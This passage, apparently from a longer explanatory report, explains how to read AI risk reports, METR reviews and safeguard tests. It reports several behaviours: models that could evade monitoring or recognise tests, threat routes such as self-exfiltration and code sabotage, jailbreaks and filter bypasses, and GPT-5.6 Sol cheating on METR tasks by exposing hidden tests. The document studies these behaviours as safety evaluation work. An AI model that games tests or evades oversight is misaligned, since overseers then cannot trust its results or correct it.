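| Unknown and severe, but only in certain situations | Expected harm is "low" (Claim 4) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
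| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist (Claim 3) | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |

In Claim 7, Anthropic says it has considered the threats well enough. It lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or planting hidden flaws in code to help a future model. In Claim 8, it argues there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

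Claim 1, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", supports most of the others. Strong covert capabilities here means the ability to get around the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If the claim is true, Anthropic would probably have noticed a badly misaligned model, so not having seen one is good evidence that there isn't one. If it is false, Anthropic could have missed the misalignment, and its safeguards could also miss the resulting harm.

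An example with invented numbers shows how much doubt about Claim 1 can change a risk estimate. Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing, and a 30% chance that the safeguards then fail to stop a catastrophe. The risk is 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. If Claim 1 is false, suppose the two chances are 10% and 90%, for a risk of 9%. Someone who is 90% sure of Claim 1 should then put the overall risk at 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 9%, or about 1.2%. That is about four times the risk they would report if they assumed Claim 1 was true, and more than three quarters of it comes from the 10% chance that the claim is false.

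Claim 5 shows the same dependence. Anthropic argues in part that a model would probably have to try something harmful many times, that some attempts would be monitored, and that the monitors would catch at least one. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one of ten independent attempts is 97%. But a model that could tell when it wasn't being monitored would make all ten attempts then, and the 97% would no longer apply.

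Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. Two of the four limitations it names are that models may have stronger covert abilities and may recognise tests more often than it believes. Naming them lets readers see what could overturn the rating. Anthropic could also help readers by saying how far the rating would move if either were true.

A weapons rating that assumes a safeguard is working has to change if the safeguard turns out to have been off, even if the model is the same. Constantin reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic also downgraded one of its February verdicts in August, after finding that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors.

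### How METR grades an argument

METR has reviewed several of these reports for Anthropic. In its October 2025 review, it judged each major claim separately on three dimensions:

- **Adequacy of information:** does Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or does it leave gaps that it could easily fill?
- **Analytical rigor:** does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic realistic about how strong the evidence is?
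- **Agreement with the claim:** does METR think that evidence in the report "or from other sources" strongly supports it?

The words "or from other sources" allow METR to agree with a conclusion even if it finds the argument for it weak, so it can give a high score for agreement and a low one for rigor.

METR also sorts the problems it finds into minor, significant and critical issues. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue probably does affect it. These categories determine the grades for information and rigor. "Sufficient" means METR found no issues or only minor ones, "non-critical" means it found at least one significant issue, and "critical" means it found at least one issue severe enough to make it disagree with the key conclusion.

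"Non-critical" is the middle grade of three, and a claim gets it only if something significant is wrong. The name is unfortunate because it sounds like a pass with small reservations, so anyone who quotes it should quote the definition too.

The 2025 results were mostly favourable. METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it graded and "mostly" agreed with the other two. No claim got a "critical" grade. METR listed nine minor issues and three significant ones. An earlier version of its review had listed 17 and six, but Anthropic fixed many of those problems before publication. The first significant issue was that a model might hide bad goals without ever writing them down in its reasoning. The second was that Anthropic might have underestimated how much the model's recognition of tests affected the results. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it decided which kinds of sabotage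 were too complex for the model.

METR's questions also turned up new facts. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who checked only the logic would have missed this, because an argument can be valid even if it relies on a false claim.

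METR raised a minor issue that applies to almost any safety report: Anthropic should have been clearer about which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. Without this, a reader who learns that one test was faulty cannot tell whether the rating should change.

### Right conclusion, weak argument

METR still used the same headings when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026. But during 2026, its judgement of the conclusions increasingly differed from its judgement of the arguments.

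| METR's review | On the conclusion | On the support for it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Agreed that the risk was very low | "Rigorous enough in total" |
| May 2026, automated research | Agreed that the risk was very low | "Inadequate to establish this" |
| October 2026, misalignment | Agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low | "Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
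| November 2026, automated research | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed | Much of the evidence had several plausible readings |

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers automated research. METR thought that a staff survey, one of the main pieces of evidence, revealed little about the overall risk. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

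METR nevertheless called these problems "significant" and not "critical". This fits the 2025 definitions, under which an issue is critical only if it is likely to affect the conclusion, because other evidence supported the conclusion here. The severity label therefore depends partly on what else the reviewer knows. A reviewer with no other evidence could find a "critical" issue in the same weak argument. A summary that mentioned only "significant issues" would make the report look better than METR found it, and one that mentioned only "inadequate" evidence would make the model look more dangerous than METR found it.

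In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which is compatible with judging the risk to be low.

First, one conclusion is about the risk of a catastrophe, and the other is about whether the models are misaligned at all. A model can be misaligned but too weak to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed with the "low" rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to their training or to Anthropic's safeguards. Limited abilities can support a low rating without any evidence that the models are aligned.

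Making a best guess takes less evidence than ruling something out. Suppose a reviewer thinks the risk is most likely around 1%, but could imagine learning something that would raise that estimate to 10%. The reviewer can fairly say the risk is "probably low", but would need evidence that excludes the 10% to say "we have ruled out a high risk". METR was in a similar position because it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

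The reason for the agreement also affects how long it will last. If a model is safe because it has good aims, its more capable successor may be safe too, provided the aims carry over, whereas a model that is safe because it is weak becomes less so with every improvement. Redwood Research argues, in discussing the April assessment, that such assessments are not yet critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. On that view, the gap between a "low" rating and a weak argument is tolerable today, but someone has to close it before models become much stronger.

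Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their agreement should therefore count as an expert opinion on Anthropic's case, not as a second set of tests. The headlines "METR confirms that Claude is safe" and "METR finds that Claude is dangerous" would both overstate the review's conclusion. A headline covering both points might read "METR thinks the risk is low, but says Anthropic has not ruled out misalignment".

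### A warning threshold that may already have been crossed

In November, METR reviewed another part of the same August report, which covers the risk that AI speeds up research so much that people lose control of it or power shifts abruptly. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's threshold is "a doubling of the pace of progress" from the rate before AI began to help. Anthropic said its models had not reached this threshold, but that it was "less confident" in the assessment.

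In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning. The two conclusions are consistent, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger.

Anthropic and METR may also have differed more in their wording than in their view of the evidence. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI, so any figure for the speed-up is an estimate with a wide margin of error. Suppose the best estimate is that AI has multiplied the pace by 1.7, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 2.4. A developer could write that the threshold of 2 "has not been met" because the best estimate is below it, while a reviewer could write that the models have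 "plausibly" crossed it because 2 is inside the range. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers would call this result inconclusive.

The real evidence seems to have been at least as unclear as this example. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the review, says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted is open to several plausible interpretations, and reports significant uncertainty among researchers at both organisations.

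The choice between "not met" and "plausibly crossed" matters more for an early warning than for most results. If the warning exists to give people time to prepare, waiting for proof that the model has crossed the line uses up some of that time. A developer could decide in advance that the warning applies as soon as it can no longer show that the model is below the line. Under that rule, the developer in the example would have had to act when the top of the range passed 2, even though its best estimate was still below 2. It should describe that step as a precaution, since "the model has doubled the pace of research" would overstate the same evidence in the other direction.

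## Results about safeguards: mitigated or bypassed

A safeguard stops a model from giving harmful help that it could otherwise give. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. To show that a safeguard works, testers have to measure the harm both with and without it. If they test only with the safeguard on and see little harm, they can't tell whether the safeguard stopped the harm or the model was too weak to cause any.

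Suppose testers send 100 dangerous requests and count the answers that would help an attacker. Without a safeguard, a weak model gives 8 such answers and a strong one gives 80. The developer then adds either a useless safeguard or one that stops nine in ten of these answers.

| | Useless safeguard | Good safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 8 helpful answers | About 1 |
| Strong model | 80 | 8 |

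The weak model with the useless safeguard and the strong model with the good one both give 8 helpful answers. If an attacker gets around the safeguard, the weak model still gives only 8, but the strong one may give 80. The strong model's developer therefore has to guard its weights and keep testing the safeguard, while the weak model's developer mainly has to fix the safeguard before building something stronger.

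### Two measurements on four models

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ask developers to publish both measurements, which they call "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" evaluations. Their longer paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviews what developers had disclosed by early 2025. OpenAI had compared o1 with and without safeguards. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but had not reported how often those versions still refused requests. Meta had described some tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused requests.

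The researchers then tried both measurements on four models. For the first, they had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. These test knowledge that could help someone make a weapon but are mild enough that the models almost never refuse them. For the second, GPT-4o rewrote the questions as open-ended requests. The researchers kept the 39 that a separate classifier rated unsafe and had an automated grader judge whether each model complied.

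| Model | Knowledge questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The knowledge scores suggest that a stolen or jailbroken copy of o1 would be more useful to an attacker than one of Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the last column alone makes the two models look about equally risky. (A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.) Using limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, Bowen and colleagues class o1 as a capable model with working safeguards and GPT-4o as a capable model with poor ones. The other two models fall below both limits.

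The researchers call these limits arbitrary, and the classification depends heavily on them. If 80% is an acceptable knowledge score, all four models count as weak, and GPT-4o's compliance becomes a warning about its successors. The sample is also small. Complying with five of 39 requests gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 27%, so the test can't show that any of these models is below the 20% limit. It would also be unfair to report that "GPT-4o can help build chemical weapons", since answering multiple-choice questions is very different from guiding someone through the work.

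Bowen and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Developers should report dangerous abilities without safeguards, refusals with them, and how well the safeguards resist attack.
- They should at least disclose whether a model crosses set capability thresholds, and give confidential details to a government institute if publishing them would be dangerous.
- Government safety agencies should get access to versions without safeguards, under strict security.

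One objection to testing a model both with and without its safeguards is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If a model can't do anything dangerous, it doesn't matter today whether it refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues accept that such a model may be safe to release, but want its safeguards tested anyway because a more capable successor will need them. The objection is weaker when the developer relies on the safeguards, because readers then need the result without them to know how much harm they prevent. Another objection is that a version without refusals is dangerous if stolen, so building one only for testing creates a new risk. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage that risk.

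Results with and without safeguards can differ widely, as they do for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. On tests of skills such as writing exploits, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because its filters detect hacking requests and hand them to that older model. The claim "Fable 5 is no better at hacking than Opus 4.8" is therefore true of the public product but not of stolen weights, which could be run without the filters.

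### From "it can't" to "we can contain it"

Until spring 2025, leading developers mostly argued that their models could not give serious help with biological weapons. During that year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began to say that their strongest models might be able to, and that safeguards would keep attackers from getting that help.

Arguing that safeguards contain an ability takes different evidence from arguing that the model lacks it. To argue that a model lacks an ability, a developer tests it without safeguards and shows that the testers tried hard enough to bring the ability out. That conclusion can hold until the model changes or someone finds a better way to elicit the ability. To argue that safeguards contain an ability, the developer has to show that attackers can't get it through the public service and can't steal the weights, since a filter on the company's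 servers wouldn't apply to a stolen copy. The developer also has to account for customers who can retrain the model, and for staff and contractors who use it without the normal filters. This evidence goes out of date faster, because changing one setting can remove a safeguard even if the model stays the same.

Safeguards can also block harmless requests along with dangerous ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. This frustrates biologists, but it makes the safety claim easier to support, since the filter doesn't have to distinguish good intentions from bad. If a developer later narrows the block so that biologists can work, it has to test the filter again. A report should therefore identify the versions of both the safeguard and the model.

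### Five claims behind one word

A developer that writes "we have mitigated this risk" could mean any of five things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard exists | A description of what it should stop | It may not work |
| It is on everywhere | A list of every route to the model, with a check of each | It may be easy to defeat |
| It passed a fixed test | Results on the same requests with and without it | Attackers may try other requests |
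| It withstood determined testers | Who attacked it, for how long and with what access | Others may be better or more patient |
| It has held in use | Monitoring records, with an estimate of what monitoring misses | Misuse may have gone unnoticed |

A developer can't infer how much traffic a filter covers from how well it resists attack, or the reverse. A filter that withstands a month of expert attacks gives no protection on traffic that never passes through it, and one that runs on all traffic may fail against the first clever attacker.

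Model cards have sometimes said only that a risk was mitigated, not how the safeguard could be bypassed. According to Bowen and colleagues, Google's card for Gemini 1.5 stated that the model refused more often than earlier ones but gave no refusal rates. Google also let customers retrain the model on data of their choice, which the researchers thought made the safeguards trivial to remove. A description of a safeguard is more useful if it includes the safeguard's limits. Anthropic, for example, has published a list of which cyber harms Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to stop. If someone got help with a harm the classifiers were not designed to stop, a reader who had seen only "mitigated" would wrongly think the safeguard had failed.

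The 39 requests in FAR.AI's study are a fixed test. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, so they are good for comparing models. But the requests stay the same after a refusal, whereas an attacker would change them, and a developer can train a model to refuse those particular requests.

### 133 million exchanges without the filter

Anthropic released its first models with blocking filters against biological weapons in May 2025. Its August 2026 risk report revealed that, from then until April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says, citing the report, that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of those people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

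The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic. Nobody could have found a problem without checking the raw transcripts. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even attackers with basic technical training. Anthropic wrote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of them.

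Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 more came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations covered material that could be used for good or harm.

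This is reassuring, within limits. If none of 30 randomly chosen transcripts is a problem, up to about 35 of the 378 still could be, at 95% confidence. The search's reliability also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It is more worried about an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

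The biological filters did not run on the contractor traffic, so nobody had bypassed them. The February risk report should have listed the contractor platforms as "untested", but according to The Next Web, Anthropic had not considered them as a source of risk. It has since changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". A fair summary would be: "From May 2025 to April 2026, our biological filters did not run on contractor traffic. An automated search of that traffic, followed by a manual check of 92 transcripts, found no clear misuse." Reports that cite the figure of 133 million should explain that it counts exchanges of every kind, and that nothing suggests more than a tiny share involved weapons.

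A small gap in coverage can matter more than a weakness in the filter. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the harmful requests that reach it, but 2% of harmful requests take a route that has no filter. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 98 get through the filter and 200 bypass it. Even a perfect filter would prevent only about a third of the remaining harm, and attackers who learn about the open route will all use it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the August report, saying that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may well have found a way to avoid them.

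The contractor platforms had a second problem. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. The key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview without the blocking biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the route from an outside tip and closed it the same day.

Some exceptions are deliberate. Anthropic gives some outside testers models with reduced cyber safeguards, because testers can't measure an ability that a filter hides. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A developer that claims full coverage should list such exceptions and give each one's share of traffic.

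### What determined testers achieved

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. But safeguards had improved. For some kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives similar figures in hours. The time the institute's red team, which Davies leads, needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with openly published weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies credits the improvement to engineering work, and found that a model's general ability explained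 only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, reports that in the spring of 2026 the lab's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's then-newest chatbot in about six hours. Two months later, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four models under identical conditions by a different measure, the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken, and the estimated costs for the four models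 differed more than a hundredfold.

All of these results are easy to exaggerate in one direction or the other.

| Result | Overstatement | Supported wording |
|---|---|---|
| The institute found a vulnerability in every system | "Safeguards fail 100% of the time" | "Experts found at least one way past the safeguards of every system they tested" |
| One model took 40 times as much effort as another | "The new model is 40 times safer" | "For some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort" |
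| The red team got hacking tips in six hours | "Anyone can turn the chatbot into a hacker in an afternoon" | "A government red team got hacking tips in about six hours" |
| Two models withstood FAR.AI's attacks | "These models can't be jailbroken" | "FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000" |

The institute's success against every system is consistent with FAR.AI's failure against two, because they tested different models and FAR.AI's result covers only the attacks it ran. A better-funded team might have succeeded. Results also depend heavily on who does the testing. Mowshowitz concludes from the August risk report that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods are. If so, a developer that reports only its own team's failure to break a filter offers fairly weak evidence.

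The hours needed to bypass a safeguard are a poor measure of protection against patient attackers. A seven-hour delay will discourage someone who is merely curious, but it is very little compared with the months a weapons project would take.

Reports should also separate universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, from narrow ones, which may work on only one topic. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks, and the objection has some merit, because an attacker with one weapon in mind doesn't need help with everything else. But a long project raises many different questions, and someone who needs a new jailbreak for each will make slow progress and have more chances of being caught. "No universal jailbreak found" is useful as long as the report also gives the number of narrow ones. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale for the severity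 of jailbreaks, which could make such counts easier to compare.

After a successful attack, the red team shares its results with the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies told The New York Times. Until someone has retested the fix, the developer could write "bypassed in May; fix reported, not yet retested".

### Holding up in use

A safeguard faces its most realistic test once the public can use it, but the results are hard to interpret because successful attackers don't report themselves. In September, Anthropic (2026) published cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, all of which involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The absence of Fable 5 from these cases doesn't show that its stronger safeguards held, because it was available for only part of that period and the list leaves out any misuse that nobody noticed.

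Even a known case can count for or against a company's safeguards. If the company closes an attacker's account after a week of harmful conversations, its monitoring worked, but its other safeguards failed to block the first request. The report should record both results and how far the attacker got.

The statement "We have detected no misuse" is informative only if the company would probably have detected misuse. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, that statement would have meant almost nothing for eleven months, because the setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging. A developer can measure its chances of detection by having staff send harmful requests without warning the monitoring team. If the team notices 30 of 100 requests, a month with no detected misuse is weak evidence that nobody misused the model.

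### What to keep secret

Developers and testers have good reason not to publish everything they find. A published jailbreak would help attackers until the company fixed the safeguard, and it might still work against other models afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute keeps the details of its high-risk test tasks private. After its red team got one AI system to give a recipe for a lethal mixture, The New York Times agreed not to name the system.

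Readers lose little when a report keeps the method secret, because they can judge a safeguard without knowing how to defeat it. They need to know how long the testers worked, how often they succeeded, whether the bypass was general and whether anyone retested the safeguard after the repair. Security is rarely a good reason to omit these details. Withholding the system's name for long is harder to justify, because it keeps customers and regulators, as well as attackers, from learning which product is weakest. FAR.AI named all four models on its leaderboard, which rewards the developers with better safeguards but also helps criminals choose a target. A reasonable compromise is to give the developer a fixed time to make repairs and then publish the name and the outcome.

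An outsider can also check whether the secrecy is justified. For its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to an internal review team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses that it used non-public material. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but they no longer depend on the developer alone.

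Sometimes a short description could replace a complete redaction. For the August report, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to check a draft against internal records. According to The Next Web, the model's review objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. A developer can describe a bypass in the same abstract way. With invented figures, such a statement might read:

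"The model gave useful answers to 60 of 100 dangerous chemistry requests with safeguards off, and to one with them on. The filter runs on all public traffic, but not on traffic from 40 of our own researchers. Five outside experts attacked it for 200 hours in total and found one bypass, which worked only for chemistry. After we fixed the filter, they tried the bypass again, along with 20 variations, and none worked. We have given the bypass method to the government's testers and will not publish it."

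## Results that could not be measured

A test can fail to produce a usable measurement even when the model finishes every task. The model may have cheated, the tasks may have been too easy to find its limit, or it may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. In all three cases, a report should give the reason along with the label "unmeasurable", because readers can often tell from the reason whether the score is probably too high or too low.

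### The 50% time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

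chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person can do in two hours, or that it works alone for that long. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, since each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check.

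### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR ran this test on GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

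The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

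Horizon estimates can be so far apart because the curve magnifies differences in success rates on the longest tasks. Suppose b is 0.6. A model that solves 45% of 16-hour tasks then has a horizon of about 11 hours, while one that solves 85% of them has a horizon of about 290 hours.

Each row of the table also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often Sol finishes a task within the rules, but a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success measures how often Sol gets a passing score by any means, including means that would be useless in a job with no hidden answer to find. Discarding the cheating attempts roughly estimates what Sol would have done without cheating. It assumes the remaining runs are typical, and it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

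Drug researchers face the same choice when patients in a trial take a second painkiller, and they are supposed to decide in advance how to count those patients. METR had also decided in advance, so it could have published only the 11.3-hour figure. It was right to show the other two figures, because the result changes so much depending on how cheating is counted. The true figure could also be below 11.3 hours, since METR can only mark down the cheating it catches.

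A fair summary would be: "We could not measure Sol's time horizon because it cheated so often. Our standard method gives about 11 hours, but other ways of counting the cheating give 71 hours and more than 270 hours."

METR still inferred, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend in AI abilities, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a good way to handle a failed measurement, because readers can see that the conclusion rests on other evidence. But that evidence is weaker than a working test would have been. OpenAI supplied the scores and also had the right to review METR's text. The trend indicates what a typical new model can do, so it is least useful for spotting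 an exception.

Transformer's headline *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* is accurate about the time horizon. It doesn't follow that METR learned nothing about Sol's ability or that Sol is unusually dangerous, though someone who read only the headline might think so.

Cheating itself can be measured, but the rate depends on the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often each of five models cheated on hacking exercises. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Sol came second, behind an older model. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. It is therefore correct to write that "Sol cheated more than other public models in METR's tests", but "Sol cheats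 more than other models" is too broad.

### When the tasks are too easy

METR's suite contains few tasks that would take a person longer than a day or two. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

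Suppose a test suite has only four 16-hour tasks and none longer, and a model solves three of the four. The 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from 19% to 99%, so its time horizon could be anywhere from well below 16 hours to hundreds of hours. The suite has no tasks over 16 hours that would settle the matter. A single figure such as "20 hours" would seem to describe the model's ability, but it would mostly reflect the length of the longest tasks. "At least" is the right wording because it sets no upper limit.

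Reporting 16 hours as a minimum can mislead, because the 95% interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours. A more careful version would be: "Our best estimate of the time horizon is 16 hours or more (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours). With our tasks, we cannot distinguish a horizon of 16 hours from a much longer one."

Rankings in this range are also unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. Transformer ranks Sol, at 11.3 hours, roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, but the three intervals overlap so much that these figures give little support for any ranking.

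Comparing models task by task works better. METR (2026) did this in a quick test of Claude Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally outperformed the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR could therefore say that the new model was stronger, but could not set an upper limit on its ability.

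METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Part of the evidence was that the model still sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Even when a test is nearly saturated, a handful of such failures is enough to cast doubt on "reliably", but they are much weaker evidence about what the model can do at its best. METR also correctly called its results "consistent with" a roughly on-trend advance, but results with no upper limit would also be consistent with a bigger one.

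Another weakness of the longest tasks is that METR often has to estimate how long they take a person. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in these times might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. But METR also averages only successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

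The speed of progress is a firmer result than any one horizon. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time of horizons moved by less than 10% under every variation, but those variations all used the same tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its suite in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a tenfold increase in horizon is much easier for a model from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

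"At least 16 hours" also applies only to tasks like METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies, both at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam compared an extrapolation with a different kind of measurement. But the gap is consistent with METR's own finding that models do worse on messier tasks, so the horizon for real work could be shorter than 16 hours.

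METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

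Tasks such as designing evaluations again show a limit to what AI can do, but their results depend on human judges. The results support the statement "METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful" but not "AI cannot design evaluations", because another judge, a better prompt or the next model could produce a different result.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most in tests of tendency, where testers want to know what the model would do if the situation were real. It does not invalidate every test, since a model that solves a hard problem is able to solve it even if it knows the problem is an exercise.

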